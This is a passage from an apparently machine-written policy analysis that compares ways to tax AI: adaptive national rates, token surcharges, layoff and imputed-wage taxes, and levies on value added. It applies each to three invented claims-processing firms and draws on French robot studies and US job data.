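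Choi and Connell argue that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up should both commit to the rule in advance. This is plausible if the two sides disagree only about jobs. But in a January abstract, Choi (2026) lists safety risks among the reasons people want to slow AI, and someone worried about those risks is unlikely to agree to subsidize AI because wages rose.

### When the best policy switches from a subsidy to a tax

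*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also finds that the best policy can change from subsidizing AI to taxing it. In its model, the change depends on the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, not on whether wages in general are falling. More traditional capital, such as machines and buildings, raises cognitive workers' relative pay, and more AI lowers it.

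The government wants to help whoever is worse off but, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' robot tax model, sees only what people earn. The argument for the subsidy and the tax then runs as follows:

1. Suppose cognitive workers can earn $50 an hour and manual workers $25. A manual worker earns $50,000 in 2,000 hours, and the government adds a benefit.
2. A cognitive worker could earn the same $50,000 in 1,000 hours, collect the benefit and enjoy the free time. If the benefit is too generous, many will do so, which limits how much the government can redistribute.
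3. If AI lowers cognitive pay to $40, earning $50,000 takes 1,250 hours. Posing as a manual worker is less attractive, so the government can help manual workers more. It should subsidize AI and tax traditional capital.
4. If AI lowers cognitive pay to $20, cognitive workers become the ones who need help. They earn $40,000 in 2,000 hours, and a manual worker could earn that in 1,600 hours and claim their benefit.
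5. If AI then lowers cognitive pay to $15, the manual worker needs only 1,200 hours to match a cognitive worker's $30,000. More AI now makes redistribution harder, so the government should tax it and subsidize traditional capital.

The abstract places the turning point where cognitive workers "start to consider switching to manual jobs", but workers in the formal model can never change type. There, the tax is justified because manual workers are tempted to earn less and collect help meant for cognitive workers. The two accounts agree only that manual work has become the more attractive kind. Growiec and colleagues also assume which group is tempted in each case and derive only whether AI should be taxed or subsidized, so the paper gives neither a tax rate nor a date for the turning point. A universal basic income would not change their results.

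The two proposals can lead to opposite policies. The table below assumes that cognitive and manual workers work equal numbers of hours, and that the better-paid group is the one tempted to earn less.

| Change in hourly pay | Average pay | Rule based on average wages | Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive from $50 to $40, manual from $25 to $27 | Down 11% | Tax AI | Subsidize AI |
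| Cognitive from $24 to $25, manual from $26 to $30 | Up 10% | Subsidize AI | Tax AI |

They differ because Choi and Connell want to slow harmful displacement, while Growiec and colleagues want to make redistribution cheaper. At today's pay levels, the second aim probably favors a subsidy, provided AI narrows the gap between cognitive and manual pay. The evidence on that is mixed. Aum and Shin found that AI reduced employment among more educated Koreans, which fits the assumption, but in Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, cheaper AI slightly widens the American pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. If AI widens the gap, the second aim instead favors taxing AI now.

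### One rate for every buyer

An economy-wide rate spares officials the hardest part of applying every earlier definition. Under Choi and Connell's rule, officials don't have to read an insurer's internal memos, estimate how many clerks it would otherwise employ, or sort its AI conversations. They need national statistics and a record of AI sales. They still have to decide which sales count as AI, which is difficult for bundled software and privately run models.

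The drawback of this simple design is that firms pay the same rate however they use AI. Suppose wages fall and the rate rises to 5 percent. An insurer that spends $15 million on AI to replace clerks pays $750,000, and so does an engineering firm that spends the same amount on tools for engineers it is still hiring. If wages rise and the rate becomes a 5 percent subsidy, both firms receive $750,000, even though the insurer dismissed its staff.

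Like Casar's tax, a 5 percent rate would prevent some so-so automation. But it would also stop an engineering firm from buying a tool worth only slightly more than its price, even if the tool made the engineers more valuable. The threshold tax on automated tasks would not apply to that tool.

A negative rate, unlike an ordinary tax, would reward companies for making sham sales. If two companies each sold the other $100 million of AI services that neither needed, a 5 percent subsidy would pay them $10 million in total. Officials would have to check whether anyone had used the AI, so the metering problems of a token tax would return whenever wages rose.

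### Wages, employment or labor's share

The choice of indicator can matter as much as the choice of tax base. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show how a rule based on average real wages and one based on unemployment would have reacted in three months when AI had little effect on either:

| Month | Average real hourly pay | Unemployment | Wage rule | Unemployment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
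| October 2009 | Up more than 2% over the year | 10.0% | Subsidy | Tax |
| April 2020 | Up about 5% in one month | 14.8% | Subsidy | Tax |
| June 2022 | Down more than 3% over the year | 3.6% | Tax | No tax, or a subsidy |

Average pay jumped in April 2020 because so many low-paid workers lost their jobs in the pandemic that the people still employed were better paid on average. An index that holds the mix of jobs fixed would avoid this false gain, but it would still have shown one in 2022, when prices rose faster than pay.

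Average pay can also rise while the workers the tax is meant to protect lose pay. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models temporary taxes on new technology, and in its model real wages fall for the workers the technology disrupts and rise for everyone else. If everyone earned the same before, and 5 percent of workers lose a fifth of their pay while the rest gain 2 percent, average pay rises by about 0.9 percent, so a rule based on the average would result in a subsidy.

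Legislators could instead tie the tax rate to the pay of workers whom AI can replace. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a government that redistributes just enough to keep these workers' pay at its starting level, while other workers still gain because total output has grown. The necessary tax rate changes as AI becomes more productive, and under some conditions it rises throughout the transition. To apply this, officials would have to decide which occupations are at risk. This is easier than classifying purchases but still open to dispute, because the evidence on exposed occupations conflicts.

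The usual unemployment rate can miss workers displaced by AI because, as *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* points out, it counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. Suppose 95 of 100 people have jobs and the other 5 are looking, so unemployment is 5 percent. If AI eliminates three jobs, and those three workers and two of the original five stop looking, unemployment falls to 3.2 percent even though only 92 people are working. The plan favors using the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, and suggests an index that adds together unemployment, underemployment and lost wages. Casar's bill partly addresses the problem by using a measure that includes discouraged workers.

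Labor's share of income comes closest to measuring the tax revenue at risk, but whether it falls can depend on whether depreciation is subtracted from output. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays $60 in wages and loses $10 to depreciation. It then installs servers that wear out quickly, so output rises to $105 and depreciation to $15, while wages stay at $60. Labor's share of gross output falls from 60 to 57 percent, but its share after depreciation stays at two-thirds. A tax rate that rises when labor's share falls would therefore increase only if it were tied to the gross share.

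A falling labor share doesn't necessarily mean that workers would benefit from a higher tax. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, automation always lowers labor's share in the long run, yet workers do best if the government cuts capital taxes during the transition. Their gain is small, equivalent to 0.7 percent of their consumption, compared with 21.6 percent for entrepreneurs. Still, in that model, a rule that raises capital taxes when labor's share falls would raise them when workers would benefit from a cut.

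### Telling automation from a recession

Unemployment rises in every recession, so a tax tied to it would have risen in 2009 regardless of AI use. Choi and Connell's alternative indicator, unemployment caused by AI, avoids this problem in principle, but someone would have to estimate how much unemployment AI caused. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood could conclude only that recent weak job figures "may be AI-related", which is not precise enough to set a tax rate.

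Combining several indicators would help distinguish AI's effects from those of a recession. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on large firms' AI-related capital income, with the revenue going mainly to people likely to spend it. The surcharge could start when AI investment grows quickly, gains on shares are concentrated, little of the new income reaches workers, and labor's share of income falls. An ordinary recession rarely produces this combination, because investment and share prices usually fall too. But if an oil shock caused layoffs during an AI investment boom, the surcharge might still start even though AI hadn't caused the layoffs.

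The independent body could also compare occupations. If claims clerks were losing jobs much faster than nurses in the same states, a general recession would be a less likely explanation. Such comparisons would give the body better evidence than a national average, although the Korean studies made similar comparisons and reached different conclusions about AI.

### Late figures and early buyers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly job figures within weeks, revises them over the next two months, and later checks them against employers' tax records. In September 2025, its preliminary annual revision removed 911,000 jobs from the count for March of that year, about 0.6 percent of the total. A tax rate based on the first figures could have been too low for months, and the government could not practically collect the difference from AI customers afterward. Waiting for the final figures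 would avoid that mistake but delay the response by up to a year. If wages fell in 2027 and the tax rose in 2028, companies might not change their plans until 2029, when wages could already be recovering.

Better statistics would shorten the delay. Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act seems to contain the most comprehensive proposals for measuring and forecasting AI's effects on work, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*. Averaging the figures over a year or two would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

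Companies could buy before the rate rose, as Korean firms had reason to do in 2017. A tax on AI use is harder to avoid this way, because an insurer can't process next year's claims in advance. It could prepay for three years of service, but the law could charge the tax when the insurer uses the AI rather than when it pays. The tax might not apply at all if the insurer bought its own servers to run an open-weight model.

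Jobs are harder to restore than to protect. Once the insurer has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its claims department around AI, a 5 percent tax is unlikely to make it hire them back. Expecting a tax might make the insurer hesitate before dismissing them, but it would have no reason to keep clerks just to hold the rate down, because one insurer barely affects national wages.

A planned end date would avoid some of these problems. Nathan Zorzi of Dartmouth and Martin Beraja of MIT would tax automation only while existing workers change jobs or retire, and expect the tax to end after about 40 years, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). Companies could plan around such a schedule, and revised job figures would not change it. But it would commit the government to the view that automation harms workers in the meantime, a commitment Choi and Connell want to avoid.

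### Whether a legislature would keep to the formula

Supporters of adaptive laws want legislators to pass them before anyone knows how AI will turn out. An article in JOLT Digest, the online companion to a Harvard law journal, warns that new billionaires may be able to capture the process if lawmakers wait too long. The Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* suggests basing the triggers on reliable government data, such as income distributions. Agreement may well be easier while each side still expects to benefit from the formula, but the difficulty comes later, when the data come out and one side has to pay.

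A later Congress can repeal any formula that an earlier one adopts. In 1997, Congress adopted a formula that limited Medicare's payments to doctors. When it began to require large cuts, Congress postponed them 17 times and then repealed the formula in 2015. The automatic adjustment of income tax brackets for inflation has lasted since 1985, but it protects taxpayers from an increase. An AI tax that rose when wages fell would resemble the Medicare formula, because a few large companies would have a strong reason to fight each increase. The subsidy might last longer than the tax, and the policy would then help AI companies when wages rose without charging them when wages fell.

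Giving the decision to an independent body would make each tax increase less political. The Supreme Court made this legally easier in June 2025, when it upheld the system in which a federal agency sets the fee for the Universal Service Fund. But that agency calculates what a telephone subsidy program will cost, while a labor-market body would have to judge how much unemployment AI had caused. The labor-market body's independence would also be uncertain. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report, even though no company's tax rate depended on the figures. A formula fixed in law would leave less room for such pressure, but it couldn't distinguish job losses caused by automation from those caused by a recession.

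## Three firms taxed under each definition

The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same businesses, here three invented firms that process claims for insurance companies. Each starts with 100 workers paid $60,000 each, sales of $10 million, and $2 million of other inputs, such as office services. Firm A then automates, firm B builds up its business, and firm D declines.

Firm A buys an AI system for $0.6 million a year, still handles the same number of claims and cuts its staff to 80. Firm B buys the same system and takes on 40 percent more work, so it pays $0.84 million for AI and grows to 112 workers. Firm D buys no AI, loses that work to B and shrinks to 60 workers. Prices and pay stay the same, other inputs rise and fall with sales, and the figures exclude the payroll taxes that all three firms already owe.

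| | Each firm at the start | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 80 | 112 | 60 |
| Sales | $10m | $10m | $14m | $6m |
| AI | None | $0.6m | $0.84m | None |
| Other inputs | $2m | $2m | $2.8m | $1.2m |
| Value added | $8m | $7.4m | $10.36m | $4.8m |
| Wages | $6m | $4.8m | $6.72m | $3.6m |
| Value added minus wages | $2m | $2.6m | $3.64m | $1.2m |
| Wage share | 75% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 75% |

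A and B use the AI in the same way, and each now needs eight workers for every $1 million of sales instead of ten. The only difference is that B grew, and all of its new sales came from D. Together the three firms employed 300 people at the start and now employ 252.

The next table shows what each tax would cost each firm per year, assuming AI providers pass the whole tax on to their customers.

| Tax | A | B | D |
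|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cut of 2 points | $12,000 | $16,800 | $0 |
| 10% token surcharge | $60,000 | $84,000 | $0 |
| One year's 7.65% payroll tax on lost jobs | $91,800 | $0 | $183,600 |
| 25% tax on imputed wages | $300,000 | $420,000 | $0 |
| 10% residual levy, change from the start | +$60,000 | +$164,000 | −$80,000 |
| 10% surcharge on a wage share below 70% | $38,000 | $53,200 | $0 |
| AI tax on final consumers only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
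| Threshold tax on automated tasks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| National AI tax, when the rate is 5% | $30,000 | $42,000 | $0 |

### Taxes on buying AI

A credit cut like South Korea's costs B more than A because B bought more AI. The $12,000 and $16,800 figures apply only if the AI is on the list of eligible equipment, and a rented service probably wouldn't be. Neither firm would owe a tax on robots in the engineering sense, because claims software isn't a physical machine. Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Government "What counts as one robot?" and also doubted that anyone could identify a single token.

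Weinberg's 10 percent surcharge works the same way at five times the rate. Casar's bill would normally collect 3 percent, or $18,000 on A's purchase and $25,200 on B's. The firm that hired 12 people would generate more tax than the firm that dismissed 20, although Representative Jacobs said in the announcement from Casar's office that the bill would tax certain uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts." *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

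That looks less perverse once D's workers are counted. A's purchase eliminated 20 jobs. B's purchase added 12 jobs at B and eliminated 40 at D, a net loss of 28. B's AI bill and net job loss are both 1.4 times A's, so the surcharge comes to $3,000 per lost job in both cases. The match depends on where B's new work came from. If insurers had sent B claims that nobody processed before, D would still have its 100 workers and B's AI would have created 12 jobs, but B would owe the same $84,000.

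Taxes on computing power follow the same pattern, with smaller amounts. If half of each firm's AI bill goes to a data center operator, a 3 percent tax on the operator's sales adds $9,000 to A's costs and $12,600 to B's. Leddy reports that Salinas expects her tax on data centers' electricity to raise $1.76 billion a year nationally. A's and B's shares of that would not depend on what happened to their clerks.

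Some legislators would rather reward firms for helping workers use AI. Osmonbekov describes a proposed credit for 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year. If A spent enough on training, it could claim $200,000 for the 80 workers it kept. That is more than three times its token surcharge, and the credit as described doesn't depend on what happened to the other 20.

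### Taxes on lost jobs and imputed pay

One year's employer payroll tax on a $60,000 job is $4,590. If the government charges that amount for every job a firm loses, Firm A owes $91,800 and Firm B owes nothing. Firm D owes $183,600, twice as much as Firm A, although it bought no AI and its value added after wages has fallen by $0.8 million.

D owes this because the tax, like unemployment insurance, does not depend on why jobs disappear. A legislature could add a test of cause. D would then show officials the contracts it lost and owe nothing, and A would be the only firm to pay. But the tax would cover only 20 of the 60 jobs that the two shrinking firms cut.

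New York's S1854-A could have an odder result, because D might owe the surcharge when A does not. For firms of this size, the surcharge applies once technology has displaced 25 workers. A would stay below that limit with 20. D lost 40 workers, and because the bill doesn't say who must own the technology, officials could argue that B's AI displaced them. That argument would probably be hard to make in practice, since D's own records would show only that its customers left.

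Under an imputed-wage tax of 25%, A owes $300,000 because its system does the work of 20 clerks whose pay totaled $1.2 million. B has 112 people but would need 140 to process its current claims by hand, so it owes $420,000 on 28 imputed clerks.

None of the taxes in the table is large enough to make A keep its clerks. The AI saves A $0.6 million a year after subtracting its price, so a tax would have to exceed that full price to make the purchase unattractive. At these rates, the taxes would mainly raise revenue. With 48 fewer jobs across the three firms, the government loses about $220,000 a year in employer payroll tax, and the token surcharge would recover $144,000 of it.

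### Value added and final consumption

The base of a residual levy rises from $2 million to $2.6 million at A, because A replaced $1.2 million of pay with $0.6 million of AI and kept the difference. It rises to $3.64 million at B. Nearly half of B's increase would have occurred without AI, since a firm that does 40 percent more work at the old prices and costs also earns 40 percent more after wages. The levy therefore taxes B's growth as well as its automation, while D pays less than before because it shrank.

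By contrast, under a full levy on value added at a rate of 10 percent, Firm A would owe $60,000 less after replacing a fifth of its workers with AI, because its value added would fall by the price of the AI.

A surcharge on low wage shares removes the effect of growth, because the wage share is a ratio, but it also removes the only difference between A and B. Both now pay 64.9 percent of their value added in wages, so officials who saw only that figure could not tell which firm had dismissed people and which had hired. With a norm of 70 percent, B owes more than A only because it is larger.

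A could also avoid the surcharge through accounting alone. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies already move digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. If A had such an affiliate and paid it $1 million a year to license software, A's value added would fall to $6.4 million, its wage share would return to exactly 75 percent, and it would owe no surcharge.

The rule that Korinek and Lockwood prefer for the near future does not tax business inputs, so it exempts the two AI purchases and the claims processing that the firms sell to insurers.

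### The threshold tax and a national rate

A and B also owe nothing under the threshold tax on automated tasks, because each firm's AI does the work at half the cost of clerks. At the model's rate of 10.15 percent, the tax would protect A's clerks only if the AI cost at least about $1.08 million a year.

The tax is therefore not meant to prevent the job losses in the example. Acemoglu and colleagues note in a footnote that their argument for limiting so-so automation can fail when firms are waiting for technology to become available. The next task they automate may then bring a large saving, and blocking the automation would forfeit it. AI that suddenly halves the cost of processing claims fits this exception better than the main argument.

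Under Choi and Connell's proposal, A and B would pay one national rate on their AI. At 5 percent, A would owe $30,000 and B $42,000. With a 5 percent subsidy instead, they would receive the same amounts.

Even in this small example, the choice of indicator affects whether firms are taxed. If the three firms were the whole economy, 16 percent of its jobs would have disappeared, but average pay would be unchanged because everyone still at work earns $60,000. A rule that taxed AI only when average pay fell would set the rate at zero. A rule tied to unemployment would tax A and B if the 48 people without jobs kept looking for work. In a real economy, their search would probably push wages down eventually, and the first rule would then impose a tax too.

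### Jobs lost at competitors

Whether B deserves an exemption depends on how often firms like B grow by taking work from firms like D. The most direct evidence is a study of industrial robots, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo 2020), which followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew 10.9 percent more at robot buyers than at other firms, after adjusting for industry, location, size and productivity.

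The economists then measured how much each firm competed with robot buyers:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the firm's sales in the industry × share of the industry's sales made by other firms that bought robots)

D sells in only one industry, where A and B each started with a third of the sales, so its exposure is 67 percent. Most French manufacturers were far less exposed. To separate the effect of competitors from changes affecting a whole industry, the economists compared firms with the same main industry but different secondary industries, some of which had more firms buying robots than others.

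For every 10 percentage points of exposure, employment fell by 2.5 percent. The economists calculated that robot adoption of 20 percentage points, the average in their data, lowered industry employment by 3.2 percent. Growth at the firms that bought robots raised it by 0.7 percent, while losses at their competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent. A tax office that examined only the firms with robots would have seen employment grow.

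The French figures also suggest that the invented example is severe. If the estimate holds at an exposure of 67 percent, D's workforce would fall by about 15 percent, not the 40 percent in the example. Like D's, competitors' wage shares did not measurably change, which supports exempting competitors from a surcharge on low wage shares. Robot buyers' wage shares fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points, so a firm that started at 75 percent and had the average fall would end at 70.7 percent, just above the 70 percent norm, and owe nothing.

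The size of the competitors' losses is uncertain. The statistical range for the 2.5 percent figure runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 percent, and the estimate drops to about 1 percent if small firms count as much as large ones. Robot buyers may also have already been better run, so they might have taken customers from their rivals anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues leave out any jobs that higher productivity creates in other industries.

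By contrast, another French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), finds that investment in modern manufacturing equipment raises employment at the plant, firm and industry levels, even for unskilled industrial workers. However, industry employment grew only where French firms competed with imports, because the investing firms took business from companies abroad. The study's definition of equipment is broader than robots, so both studies can be right.

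A national legislature's treatment of B would then depend on where D is located. If D is a foreign company, B's purchase added 12 jobs at home and all the losses were abroad. Taxing B might protect D's workers, but the legislature would give up those 12 jobs at home.

Most of the evidence on AI covers the firms that buy it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider, to workforce data for 21,559 American firms. Employment grew by about 10 percent at the firms that spent most on AI and did not measurably change at light users. *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), an article from Wisconsin's accounting institute, WICPA, cautions that many of the AI buyers were fast-growing, venture-backed companies. Many of them would probably have hired without AI. A study of this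 kind would also count B's 12 new jobs without connecting them to D's losses.

Adopters don't all look like B, either. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that large multinational companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired fewer beginners for coding jobs but as many experienced people as before. In the Ramp data, by contrast, entry-level employment rose 12 percent at the heaviest spenders. The Copilot study warns that adopters may take market share from other firms, and it does not determine the effect on total employment. A research review, *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), lists a study of French firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020. Their employment and sales were higher overall, but the effect was slightly negative for administrative uses, the category closest to claims processing.

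Officials might be able to try taxing B for the jobs lost at D, because a few insurers sign large contracts in this market and officials could see that $4 million of work moved from D to B. If the tax equaled one year's payroll tax on the net loss of 28 jobs, B would owe about $129,000. But officials would still have to decide whether B won the work because of its AI or because D answered calls slowly. In a market with thousands of small customers, they could not trace the work, and the French method would give them only an average.

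### The definitions compared

A legislature that wants to charge A and exempt B can come closest with a tax on layoffs. If it also counts D's workers, it has more reason to tax AI purchases. The table lists each base's main weaknesses, including ways to avoid the tax that cost less than keeping the clerks.

| Tax base | What it counts | Whom it wrongly charges or misses | Data it needs | Easiest way to avoid it |
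|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed equipment | The price of machines on an official list | Charges buyers whose machines create jobs; misses rented AI | Invoices and technical descriptions | Rent the machine or buy one just outside the list |
| Automated tasks | Capital in tasks that people do almost as cheaply | Misses AI that replaces workers at a large saving | The cost of each task by hand and by machine | Overstate the labor that the machine saves |
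| Imputed wages | Human pay for the machine's work | Charges growing firms like B | Comparable pay and the number of people replaced | Claim that people never did the work |
| All lost jobs | Any fall in a firm's staff | Charges firms like D; misses new firms that start out automated | Payroll records | Use contractors from the start |
| Layoffs caused by AI | Dismissals that officials link to AI | Misses unfilled jobs and losses at competitors | Evidence of why each job ended | Wait for people to leave, or give another reason |
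| Value added other than wages | Profit, interest, rent and depreciation | Charges owners of land and patents; misses firms that pass savings on to customers | Company accounts | Pay license fees to a foreign affiliate |
| Tokens or AI sales | The quantity or price of AI services | Charges AI that helps workers; misses other software that replaces them | Providers' sales records or token logs | Run an open-weight model privately |
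| Computing power | Chips, electricity, calculations or data center sales | Charges film streaming and research; misses machines that need little computing | Meters, chip sales and operators' accounts | Use a foreign data center |
| AI for final consumers | AI services that households buy | Misses A and B entirely | Whether each buyer is a business | Buy through a company account |
| National adaptive rate | AI sales, at a rate that follows wages or jobs | Treats A and B alike; can subsidize firms that dismiss people | National statistics and AI sales records | Run a model privately, or fake sales when the rate is negative |
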